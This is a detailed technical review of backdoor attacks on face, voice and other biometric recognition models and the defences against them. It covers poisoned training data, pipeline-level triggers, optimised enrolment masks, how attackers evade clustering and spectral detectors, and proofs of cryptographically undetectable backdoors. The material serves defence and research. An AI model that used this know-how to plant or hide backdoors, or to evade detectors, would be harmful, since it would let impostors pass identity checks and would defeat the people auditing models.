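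The researchers tested it on 100 images each from PubFig (photographs of public figures), Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and CIFAR-10, using patches and make-up as triggers. The table covers the two face datasets, PubFig and LFW.

| Model | False alarms, PubFig | False alarms, LFW | Misses, PubFig | Misses, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 26.5% | 0% | 0% |
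| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.8% | 7.2% | 30% | 0% |
| o4-mini-high | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |

The vote and GPT-4.1 alone both caught every triggered image, but GPT-4.1 did so without any false alarms on faces. Voting protects against choosing a bad model, though here it did worse than the best single model. Newer models may change this comparison in either direction.

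The perfect detection rate was measured on only 27 triggered faces. A detector that missed 10% of triggers would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time. The vote also flagged 6 of 173 clean faces, or 3.5%, which would mean about 350 false alarms at a gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day.

The choice of triggers limits this result more than the small sample does. To imitate MakeupAttack, the researchers blended a preset make-up pattern into fixed parts of the face, instead of using the trained network that adapts the make-up to each person. They also named lipstick, blush and eyeshadow in the prompt, which told the models what to look for. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the models can detect make-up that looks natural.

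Real glasses would be even harder to catch. The prompt targets accessories that look digitally inserted or inconsistent, so a model that follows it should pass real glasses. Changing the prompt to report all glasses would flag every honest user who wears them. A smile used as a trigger poses the same problem. A filter that looks only at the photograph can find signs of editing or unusual objects, but it can't tell that an ordinary object or expression is a trigger, because that depends on how the recognition model responds to it.

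The resources needed to run this check are also hard to predict. The researchers describe the computation as growing in proportion to the number of images, but in their test they used commercial models through their websites, read each answer and recorded the verdict by hand. They acknowledge delays, usage limits and privacy restrictions. An operator who copied this setup would send every visitor's face to four outside companies.

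### Removing the trigger from the image

Instead of rejecting a suspicious image, an operator could try to clean it. The TrueBiometric researchers first asked the vision-language models to redraw the faces without the trigger, but some refused and others changed the person's features. They then turned to projected gradient descent, a procedure that attackers also use to create adversarial examples. It changes the image in small steps:

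new image = old image − α × sign(gradient of the loss for the correct person)

Here α is the step size. The loss is low when a classifier recognises the correct person, so each step makes that answer more likely. After 200 steps, the classifier recognised the correct person in every flagged image with a trigger. The procedure barely changed a sample of clean images, and the classifier's answers for them stayed the same.

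This success is less useful than it sounds because the procedure requires the true identity of the person in the picture, which is what the system at a border gate is supposed to determine. If Lee claims to be Atkinson and the operator uses that claim as the correct answer, the procedure will alter Lee's photograph so that the classifier is more likely to identify it as Atkinson, which helps the attack.

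The procedure also needs a classifier trained only on clean data, and an operator who had one could use it for recognition instead. A correct answer does not prove that the trigger is gone, because the largest change to any pixel averaged 22% of the full brightness range on PubFig and 33% on LFW, and changes of that size can push a classifier towards almost any answer. Cleaning makes more sense for training photographs, which already have labels, but only if those labels are correct.

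Simpler filters don't need a name, but they damage the face along with the trigger. Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed their test images and added noise to them to imitate a poor camera. The sunglasses and bandana triggers kept working even when the distortion noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary faces. For some smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell along with that accuracy. An operator who blurred every image to stop the attack would therefore turn away honest users too.

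*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) reports a similar problem with image denoising, which the researchers tested under the generous assumption that the defender already knew the trigger pattern. They concluded that denoising and the other defences they tried either had limited effect or harmed normal recognition.

A more selective filter could cut out the suspicious region and fill the gap with plausible skin. That might work well for a sticker on the cheek, but if the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the filter would have to generate the person's eyes, and the system would then be recognising someone partly from generated features.

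### Why antispoofing software does not fill the gap

Antispoofing software (presentation attack detection) looks for fakes, so it is not designed to flag a live person wearing real sunglasses or a temporary tattoo. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* used reading glasses as a trigger, and software that rejected them would be impractical at most airports because many travelers wear glasses.

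An attacker whose trigger is a digital filter or a faint overlay across the whole image may have to show the camera an edited picture on a screen or on paper, which a good antispoofing network should reject. This gives attackers a reason to use worn objects as triggers instead, and STRIP missed most of those.

At a staffed gate, the operator can also photograph the person again without their glasses or hat. If the first photograph matched Atkinson and the second doesn't, the accessory may be the trigger. Honest users will sometimes fail the second match too, and the check won't catch a trigger that is a tattoo or a facial expression.

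The antispoofing network may also have a backdoor. If one supplier provides both that network and the recognition model, the same person may have had the chance to tamper with both, so approval from one is no reason to trust the other.

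## Do the findings hold for whole systems and for other biometrics?

Most experiments described so far gave cropped faces directly to a recognition model. In a working system, a photograph first goes through several other programs, any of which may distort or reject a face with a trigger. Some of those programs are neural networks, so an attacker can backdoor them too. Le Roux and colleagues tested complete systems and found that a single backdoored network could cause false matches even when the feature extractor was clean. How often it did so depended heavily on the other networks in the system.

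### From camera to match

The systems in the study run a face detector, alignment, antispoofing, a feature extractor and a matcher, in that order. The detector outputs a box around the face and five landmarks, such as the centres of the eyes. The alignment program uses the landmarks to rotate and scale the face so that the eyes are in fixed positions, about 34 and 78 pixels from the left edge of a crop 112 pixels wide. The antispoofing network receives a larger crop, 224 pixels wide, and only faces it classifies as live go on to the extractor.

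The researchers combined two detectors, two antispoofing networks and five extractors into 20 systems. They ran 15 attack scenarios, with at most one backdoored network at a time. They added each trigger to the photograph before the first step, so it had to get through every step.

The attacks follow the all-to-one plan, in which an insider enrols with the trigger and an outsider later matches that record. The study measures success with a survival rate:

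survival rate = detection score × share passed as live × share of pairs that match

The table shows the results for one system, which uses a MobileNetV1 detector, an antispoofing network called AENet and a MobileFaceNet extractor. The wave is a faint striped pattern over the whole face or, for false faces, over a small square.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Detection score | Passed as live | Pairs that match | Survival rate |
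|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector (false faces) | Wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Detector (false faces) | Patch | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% |
| Antispoofing | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Antispoofing | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
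| Antispoofing | Patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Antispoofing | Optimised patch (TrojanNN) | 99.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Extractor | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Extractor | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None | Optimised mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The patch backdoor in the extractor almost always worked when the extractor was tested by itself. In the full system, AENet stopped about four fifths of the triggered faces before they reached the matcher, and 97.8% of the pairs that did reach it still matched.

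AENet probably treats the pasted patch as a sign of a fake. The paper's tables list 96.0% as the share of ordinary live faces that AENet wrongly rejects, but this is more likely the share it accepts, since a system that rejected so many would be useless. If so, the patch cut the acceptance of live faces from 96% to about 20%. An antispoofing network can therefore catch some digital triggers by accident, though AENet let through most faces with the wave.

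The survival rate counts only one antispoofing check, but the insider has to pass one as well. With the patch, the chance that both people pass on their first try is about 4%. But both can try again, so the attackers' odds are much better than these figures at an unsupervised door with no limit on attempts.

### False faces and shifted landmarks

Le Roux and colleagues created false faces by pasting a 64-by-64-pixel square at random places in training photographs and labelling it as a face, with landmarks. The detector learned to report a face wherever the square appears. An insider can then enrol by holding up the square, and anyone who later holds up the same square will match, because the system compares two pictures of the square instead of the two people's faces.

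The landmark attack adds the trigger to real faces and rotates their landmark labels by 30 degrees. When the trigger is present, the backdoored detector outputs rotated landmarks. The alignment program then turns an upright face to correct a tilt that isn't there, so the extractor receives a crooked crop unlike anything in its training data. Crooked crops of different people can have similar embeddings.

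The wave alone may cause some of those matches, even when the landmarks are not shifted. In the antispoofing test, the alignment was normal and the extractor was clean, yet 89.6% of pairs with the wave still matched. A stronger extractor, IRSE50, separates the two effects better. It matched 21.0% of pairs when the faces had the wave but normal alignment, and 97.1% when the detector had also shifted the landmarks. The comparison is not exact, because the normally aligned faces were pictures of fakes and the others were live.

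The survival rate of 93.4% also depends on AENet. With the other antispoofing network, MobileNetV2, only about 2% of the crooked faces passed as live, and the survival rate was between 0.7% and 1.4% in at least eight of the ten systems that used it. False faces with the wave survived more consistently with either antispoofing network, between 68% and 83% of the time in at least 18 of the 20 systems.

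Inspecting the extractor would reveal neither attack, because its weights are clean. A trigger search such as DECREE would normally start from correctly aligned crops, so it would never reproduce the detector's mistake. Testing the detector on ordinary photographs would not reveal the attacks either, because the backdoored versions had average precision (a standard accuracy score) between 97.9% and 98.7%, while the two clean detectors scored 97.8% and 99.0%.

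Model pairing might miss these attacks if both extractors receive crops from the same backdoored detector. The extractors could still disagree about such strange images, but that would be a lucky side effect.

An operator could instead pair detectors. Le Roux and colleagues measured the distance between each detector's landmarks and those of another detector, MTCNN. For the system in the table, the average distance was about 14 on ordinary faces and between 126 and 150 when the strong triggers shifted the landmarks. A threshold between those values looks feasible, though the averages don't show how much the distance varies between faces. A second detector would probably find no face in a patterned square. The researchers used MTCNN only for measurement and did not test it as a defence.

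### Backdoors in antispoofing

Backdoored antispoofing networks also pass ordinary accuracy tests. Without a backdoor, the antispoofing network AENet had an equal error rate of 2.8%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 2.8% of fakes and wrongly rejected 2.8% of live faces. The four backdoored versions had rates between 2.0% and 3.4%. When tested in isolation, they accepted at least 99.9% of fakes with the trigger.

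In the full system, the wave trigger still got 97.7% of fakes accepted, but the optimised TrojanNN patch managed only 7.0%. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment damages the patch's finely tuned pattern. A trigger that works every time on prepared crops may therefore be useless in a deployed system.

The low survival rate of the ordinary patch is less reassuring because it measures matches between different people who both carry the trigger, and a clean extractor can still tell them apart. An attacker could instead hold up a printed photograph of the victim with the patch on it. The backdoor got 43.3% of triggered fakes past AENet, and a clean extractor should then recognise the victim as usual.

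The glasses raise a different problem, because a clean MobileFaceNet matched 62.5% of pairs of different people with the same digital glasses, compared with 23.8% for IRSE50. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* offers an explanation. Covering the eyes and nose in photographs of different people made the embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. Glasses that hide the eyes remove some of what the extractor relies on and put the same pattern on both faces.

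*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* presents an attack that needs no visible trigger or false labels. The attacker picks one picture of a fake, such as a face shown on a phone screen. A neural network then embeds that picture's facial features in photographs of live people while changing how the photographs look as little as possible. An antispoofing network trained on these photographs, which are still correctly labeled "live", learns to accept the chosen fake as live.

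The researchers tested two antispoofing methods, STDN and PatchNet, on two video collections. The table gives the best results for the researchers' own way of altering the photographs.

| Collection and method | Poisoned share | Error before | Error after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN, trained on prints and tested on screens | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet, new expressions and poses | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
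| OULU-NPU, PatchNet, new cameras | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

The error is the average of the rates at which the method accepts fakes and rejects live faces. It rose by half in the first row, although the paper describes it as almost unchanged. The poisoned shares are also very high, and an attacker who could replace half of a company's training data would probably have easier ways to cause harm. Each collection had only one trigger picture, so the results may depend on which picture was used.

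The researchers did not test any defences, but their poisoning method suggests one. They altered each photograph to move its face embedding towards that of the person in the chosen fake. A developer could run all the "live" training photographs through a face extractor and look for people whose photographs match someone else's, since hundreds of people matching the same stranger would strongly suggest tampering.

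Some older detectors should suit antispoofing networks because these networks have a fixed list of classes, live and fake. Le Roux and colleagues recommend protecting them with defences from the classification literature. Neural Cleanse would need a change, though, because its outlier rule compares each mask's size with the median size, and two masks are always equally far from their median. The score is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is below the cutoff of 2. A defender would have to compare the mask sizes with those from trusted antispoofing networks instead.

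Deepfake detectors, which look for digitally forged faces, can also be backdoored. *Poisoned Forgery Face* (2024) describes a backdoor attack on two detectors that look for traces of blending, SBI and Face X-ray, and on Xception, which looks for other signs of forgery. Xception was the easiest to attack, and the paper's measure of backdoor success was close to 100% for it in most cases. Such attacks matter most for services that check identity online, where an attacker can submit an edited video.

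### Tests with a real camera

Le Roux and colleagues also printed the detector triggers on paper and held them in front of a webcam. The false-face trigger had a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the attacker used the same pattern. With the landmark trigger, the detector's output flickered between normal and shifted landmarks, so the researchers did not calculate a rate.

For the extractor, they used a beige sticky note as the trigger. They photographed it 20 times from different angles, pasted the pictures into training photographs and planted an all-to-one backdoor that worked every time on digital images. They then collected photographs of ten people holding the note, in nine sessions over two days.

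The survival rate was about 70% for photographs taken on the same day, but about 20% for those taken on different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to a real attack, because an outsider would rarely arrive on the day the insider enrols. Drawing over the note, squeezing it or covering two of its sides also made the trigger fail.

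The same-day figure is still higher than the 19.8% for the digital patch, even though both systems used AENet. A real object may look more natural to an antispoofing network than a pasted square of random pixels. If so, tests with digital patches overestimate the protection that antispoofing provides.

The researchers also added a network that rejects poor-quality face images. With this check, the patch backdoor in the extractor had a survival rate of 51.3%, up from 19.8%. The check alone can't explain this increase. It removed about 10% of the faces, which could have raised AENet's acceptance rate from 20.5% to 23% at most, but the rate rose to 59.4%. The two tests must have differed in some other way, so they show little more than that most triggered faces passed the quality check.

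### What the researchers recommend

For extractors, Le Roux and colleagues recommend large training sets that cover many people and the limit on photographs per person described earlier. They also propose early identity pruning for developers who train their own extractor. For face detectors, they refer to the advice in their earlier paper on detector backdoors.

They expect model pairing to work against all-to-one backdoors too, but did not test this. They object that pairing takes more computation and needs at least one model known to be clean. That last requirement seems too strict, since pairing only requires that the two models don't share a backdoor.

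These recommendations treat each network separately. An operator should also test the assembled system, because some triggers fail before they reach the matcher and others work only because a later network mishandles a distorted face. The study does not cover systems with two or more backdoored networks. Matching backdoors in the antispoofing network and the extractor would remove the obstacle that stopped most of the patches.

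### Enrolling with an optimised mask

An attacker can get a similar result without tampering with any network. FIBA, the attack from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, needs only an insider who enrols wearing an optimised mask, a printed pattern that usually covers the eyes.

The attacker designs the pattern on a computer by minimising:

loss = −similarity + α × roughness + β × edges + γ × visual difference

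The similarity term is the average similarity between the insider's embedding and those of other people, all wearing the pattern. The roughness term favours smooth colours that a printer can reproduce. The other two terms are meant to help the pattern get past software that looks for patches or fakes, and α, β and γ set the weight of each term. The attacker uses several public face extractors so that the pattern is more likely to work on an unknown one. Fifty photographs from the internet are enough, and none has to show the people who will use the pattern.

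The researchers tested five commercial services, first with edited photographs and then with five insiders and five attackers wearing printed patterns.

| Service | Edited photographs | Printed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.66% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.55% | 8% |

The researchers also tested the attack on three access-control devices with built-in liveness checks, allowing up to three attempts to adjust the pattern. It succeeded in 13, 25 and 5 of 25 trials, respectively. When the attackers added an ordinary face mask, it succeeded in all 25 trials on every device. The mask hides most of the remaining face, so the recognition decision depends almost entirely on the pattern.

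The researchers tried to make an extractor more robust by training it to tell apart faces that all carried the same pattern. The similarity between people wearing the pattern fell at first, but further training ruined the extractor's accuracy on ordinary faces.

They advise checking for patches and fakes at enrolment, asking users to remove face masks, and combining face recognition with a second factor such as a PIN. Supervised enrolment would also help, but in their survey of users, supervision was rare both at enrolment and afterwards.

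*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* describes an earlier attack on enrolment that does not require a willing insider. The attacker installs modified LED lamps where people register. The lamps' controlled flicker leaves coloured stripes in the camera's image, and the system stores the victim's face with those stripes. Later, the attacker recreates the stripes on their own face with similar lighting. Reviewers could look for the stripes in the enrolment photographs, so keeping those photographs would make both attacks easier to investigate.

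### Slowly changing a stored record

Some systems update a user's record after each successful match to keep up with ageing or a new beard. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can exploit these updates by presenting a series of altered faces that lie between their own and the victim's. Each accepted face moves the record a little closer to the attacker's face.

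Suppose the victim's record points at 0 degrees, the attacker's embedding points at 90 degrees, and the system accepts anything within 66 degrees of the record, a similarity of about 0.4. The attacker would normally fail. But if a disguise puts them at 60 degrees, the system accepts the image and averages it with the record, which moves to 30 degrees. The attacker's undisguised face is then 60 degrees from the record and matches. The victim is 30 degrees away and still matches, so nobody notices a problem. Most systems would probably give a new image less weight, so the attack would take more steps.

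The researchers also proposed a way to detect the attack. Ordinary changes in lighting, pose and expression push the record in various directions, whereas the attacker's images push it repeatedly in the same direction. The system can compare the direction of each update with that of the previous one and raise an alarm if the two are too similar. Growing a beard could also cause a series of similar updates, so the threshold has to allow for gradual natural changes. An operator can avoid the problem altogether by updating records only under supervision.

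### Voice recognition

Speaker verification works much like open-set face recognition. A network turns a recording into an embedding, and the system compares it with the embedding stored for the claimed speaker. Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, planted a backdoor in such models by poisoning their training data.

Researchers sorted the training speakers into groups with similar voices and added a different sound to some of each group's recordings. The model learned to associate each sound with one region of the embedding space. An attacker who knows nothing about the enrolled speaker can play the sounds one after another until one produces a match.

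Using several triggers partly avoids the geometric limit on master faces. In the earlier example, one embedding could match at most six people, but 20 triggers in different regions could cover up to 120. The poor results for master faces came from backdoors with a single trigger, so they don't rule out a face recognition backdoor that uses several. An operator can make such an attack harder by locking an account after a few failed attempts. Repeated failures followed by a match are also worth investigating.

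Detectors that rely on class probabilities, including the extended version of STRIP, run into the same difficulty with voices as with faces.

### Fingerprints, irises, gait and veins

None of the detector tests described above used fingerprints, irises, gait or veins, so the case for using the detectors on those biometrics is based only on how the detectors work. That case depends largely on whether the system uses learned embeddings. Many fingerprint matchers instead compare the points where ridges end or split, and many iris systems compare binary codes computed by fixed filters. Those steps have no trained weights in which to hide a backdoor, but the same product may use a neural network to locate the iris or reject a fake finger.

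If a network produces embeddings, model pairing is the easiest method to transfer, because it needs nothing else from the models. However, the evidence that one linear layer can translate between models comes from face models. Two gait models might arrange people's embeddings so differently that the pair would raise too many false alarms to be useful. An operator can check this with clean samples before looking for any backdoor.

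Activation clustering and spectral signatures can also work on any kind of embedding, with the same requirements and weaknesses as for faces. Checking the direction of record updates requires only the stored embeddings and may be useful for voices and gait, which change over time.

A search for a trigger that makes embeddings collapse needs more adaptation, because the defender must decide what form the trigger could take. On a face, it may be a patch with a position and a colour. For a voice, the search would have to adjust a sound played alongside the speech, and for gait it might have to imitate a bag or a long coat across a whole video.

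## Can an attacker who knows the detector evade it?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests in which nobody tried to evade the detector. An attacker can download the same detector and keep changing a backdoor until it passes. DECREE missed 3 of 333 backdoored encoders, or 0.9%. If each new backdoor had the same chance of passing, an attacker who made about 330 of them would have a 95% chance that at least one passed. The buyer would see only the model that passed. The attacker might need far fewer attempts, because all three misses had the same cause.

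*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that no defence can fully avoid this problem, because finding backdoored training examples is not a well-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can try to violate it. Neural Cleanse, for example, relies on the trigger being small. Its detection rate in a test therefore depends on how many of the chosen attacks used small triggers, and reveals little about how well it would work against an attacker who avoids them.

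### Hiding poison among clean images

Clustering and spectral methods assume that a model's internal representations of poisoned images differ from those of clean images with the same label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found this separation across a wide range of existing attacks. They discuss two explanations. The trigger may produce an internal signal strong enough to outweigh the rest of the image, or the model may learn the trigger as a separate rule that has little to do with its normal task.

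Both explanations suggest that the separation should shrink if the model has to use the trigger and the image's ordinary content together. Qi and colleagues designed poisoned data that has this effect. On standard image datasets, their attacks kept a high success rate, barely reduced accuracy and got past detectors that rely on the separation. Earlier attacks reduced the separation by controlling training, but in these attacks the attacker only supplies data.

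These attacks weaken activation clustering, spectral signatures, and two newer methods of the same kind, SCAn and SPECTRE. They are weaker evidence that an attacker can evade detectors that use other signals, such as the size of a reconstructed trigger or disagreement between two models.

A one-to-one face backdoor already depends on both the trigger and the impostor's face, but this may not be enough to hide the poisoned images. Qi and colleagues discuss an earlier attack whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. That attack reduced the separation between poisoned and clean images, but a clear gap remained when training included routine random changes to the images, and an improved clustering method could still separate the two groups perfectly.

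Face recognition does give the attacker one advantage, because a margin loss already pulls poisoned and genuine photographs with the same label together.

### What "undetectable" means

Researchers could respond to each new attack with a better detector, and attackers could then evade it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an attacker could end this cycle with a backdoor that no practical test can find.

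Their definition compares two training procedures, an honest one and the attacker's. A tester receives a model from one of them and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test:

share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean models flagged ≈ 0

A test that flags 30% of backdoored models would also flag about 30% of clean ones, so an alarm would give no evidence of a backdoor. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

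The first result applies to any classifier, provided the tester has only black-box access. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check alongside the classifier. An image that contains a valid signature gets the answer the attacker chose, and every other image gets the classifier's normal answer.

Finding a valid signature by chance is practically impossible. If one input in 2¹²⁸ contained one, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about a one in 800 billion chance of success. The proof shows that cleverer searches are also infeasible, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

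The second result holds even when the tester has white-box access, which here includes the training data and every weight. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), this guarantee is strictly stronger than a black-box one, because a white-box tester can also run every black-box test. But it covers only small networks with one hidden layer of random weights, in which training adjusts only the output layer.

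In one version, each hidden unit computes the cosine of an angle, and the sign of a weighted sum of the cosines decides between two classes. The attacker draws the hidden weights so that they look random, but adding a secret pattern to any input shifts every angle by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine (cos 60° is 0.5, and cos 240° is −0.5), so a weighted sum of 0.3 becomes about −0.3 and the input moves to the other class.

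The training data and procedure are otherwise unaltered, so searching the data for poisoned examples would find nothing. Distinguishing the tampered weights from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A second version, for networks with a different kind of hidden unit, relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables in noisy data.

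### What the theorem does not show about face recognition

The white-box result does not cover an ordinary face recognition network, which has many layers and learns the weights in all of them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2022 constructions as mainly of theoretical interest for similar reasons. The theorem also doesn't prove that a backdoor planted with poisoned photographs is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably doesn't meet their definition of undetectability, because spectral methods have succeeded in detecting it.

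The black-box result is broader and concerns classifiers, but the same idea would probably work for an extractor, since a backdoor that checks for a signature could change an embedding as easily as a class. However, Eggen and colleagues note that a white-box tester could easily find the check in the weights. A signature also consists of exact values, which are hard to capture with a camera from a printed pattern. Error-correcting codes can make the backdoor tolerate small changes, but the attack still seems better suited to an online identity check that accepts uploaded images than to a border gate.

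An undetectable backdoor may also give its owner little extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine network, someone without the secret pattern can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

### Results for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. The attacker chooses a secret pattern of +1s and −1s and draws the table so that the pattern almost cancels out. For example, a row of (0.4, 0.9, −0.5) turns the pattern (1, −1, −1) into 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0. Adding the pattern to any image then barely changes the network's output.

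Honest random tables also have patterns that nearly cancel, but nobody can find them efficiently if lattice problems are hard. The attacker already knows one in the tampered table. That table is so close to an honest one that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If a network compressed the 37,632 values of a face crop to 512, the paper's formula would give a gap of about 0.12 between tampered and honest tables, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best possible tester would then correctly guess whether a table was tampered with about 56% of the time.

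This result comes closest of these to a false match, because the backdoor gives two different inputs nearly the same embedding. But the second input is the first image plus the secret pattern, so a photograph of Lee with the pattern added would match Lee, not Atkinson. Ordinary face extractors also train their first layer. The proof further requires that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

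*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that backdoors can be made undetectable in the kinds of pre-trained image classifiers people use. The attack hides a small change to the weights under random noise. The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. The attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer might notice a loss at the upper end of that range.

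The dispute over this proof is about what counts as a clean model. The proof shows that a tester can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such a noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the noisy version gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. Both points can be true. The proof doesn't rule out that a buyer who rejected any model with unexplained noise might catch the backdoor, with some false alarms.

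Eggen and colleagues instead strengthen a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable. None of the defences they tried removed it without making the model unusable. Their change ends up in the output layer, so if that layer were a face model's classification head, discarding the head would also remove the backdoor. An attacker could still tamper with the layer that produces embeddings, as the weight edits by Zehavi and colleagues show.

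| Result | Models covered | Tester's access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | One hidden layer | White-box | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | White-box | Statistical proof |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | White-box | Sparse PCA, with a noisy model as the clean reference |
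| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | White-box | Conjecture |

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to be safe from it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare such a defense to washing your hands in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), since washing removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

One method avoids running the model on the suspicious input. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly most of the time, but an attacker has corrupted its answer to 7 + 5. The user can pick a random number, such as 4, have the program compute 7 + 4 and 5 − 4, then add the results, 11 and 1, to get 12. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is wrong on 15% of inputs. The attacker can't prepare for these inputs because the user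 chooses them at random.

The same idea works when the correct answers lie close to a straight line. If the model gives 5 for an input of 2 and 9 for an input of 4, the correct answer for 10 should be 21, even if the model outputs something else. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for answers close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a further class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender needs only black-box access, but has to know that the true answers follow such a rule.

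No comparable rule is available for faces. Knowing who appears in two random photographs doesn't reveal who is in a third, so the proofs can't be used to clean a face recognition model.

A more familiar approach, randomised smoothing, adds noise to several copies of the image and combines the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is large compared with the change the trigger makes. When the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, which changes a large part of the face, that much noise would probably make the person unrecognisable too. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers for every image near the chosen one. Face backdoors already do something similar, since they have to work on many slightly different photographs of the impostor.

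A client who outsources only the computing could ask for a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure. The client would also have to check the random numbers, because the attacker in the cosine network tampers only with those. These checks don't help a buyer who relies on the supplier to choose the data and design the training.

### When can a defender catch the trigger in use?

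Offline undetectability leaves open the possibility of catching the trigger when someone presents it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the clean one on at most a small share of inputs, ε.
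4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is by the largest number of inputs that models of that type can label in every possible way. It is 3 for a straight line dividing points in a plane and enormous for large neural networks.

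In the winning strategy, the defender uses the suspicious model to label small random samples of ordinary inputs, learns a prediction for the input being tested from each sample, and takes a vote. If ε is small, few samples contain an input on which the backdoor acts, so most predictions agree with the clean model. The defender rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspicious model. This resembles model pairing, except that the defender derives the second prediction from the suspicious model itself.

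The general defense strategy takes too long to run, but efficient versions exist for any type of model that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Some types, such as decision trees, are even easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and an answer that takes 30 questions to reach applies to only about one random input in a billion. The defender can flag inputs that take unusually many questions to answer.

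Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell how it works. Their proof leaves open whether such a defence exists for the networks used in face recognition.

The second step of the game, which picks the trigger at random, is also a poor match for face recognition, where the attacker normally chooses the trigger. Christiano and colleagues need the random choice because an attacker who could pick the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead let the attacker choose the input, but assume that the correct answers come from nature and follow a simple rule.

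### Secret triggers and secret identities

A backdoor in a biometric system can be hard to find even if the attacker uses no cryptography, because a tester is unlikely to sample the right case. Suppose a tester correctly guesses that the trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses. They photograph 10,000 randomly chosen volunteers wearing them, compare each one with everyone in the gallery and find no false matches. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the backdoor works for fewer than about 3 people in 10,000. A one-to-one attack needs only one impostor, and in a city of a million the backdoor could still work for up to about 300 people.

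If the backdoor responds to an impostor's face alone, the tester needs a photograph of the impostor to trigger it. The impostor's identity then works somewhat like a cryptographic key, but a much weaker one, because photographs of the impostor may be in a public collection and a white-box defender can search the weights for clues. The proofs about signatures and lattice problems don't apply to such a backdoor.

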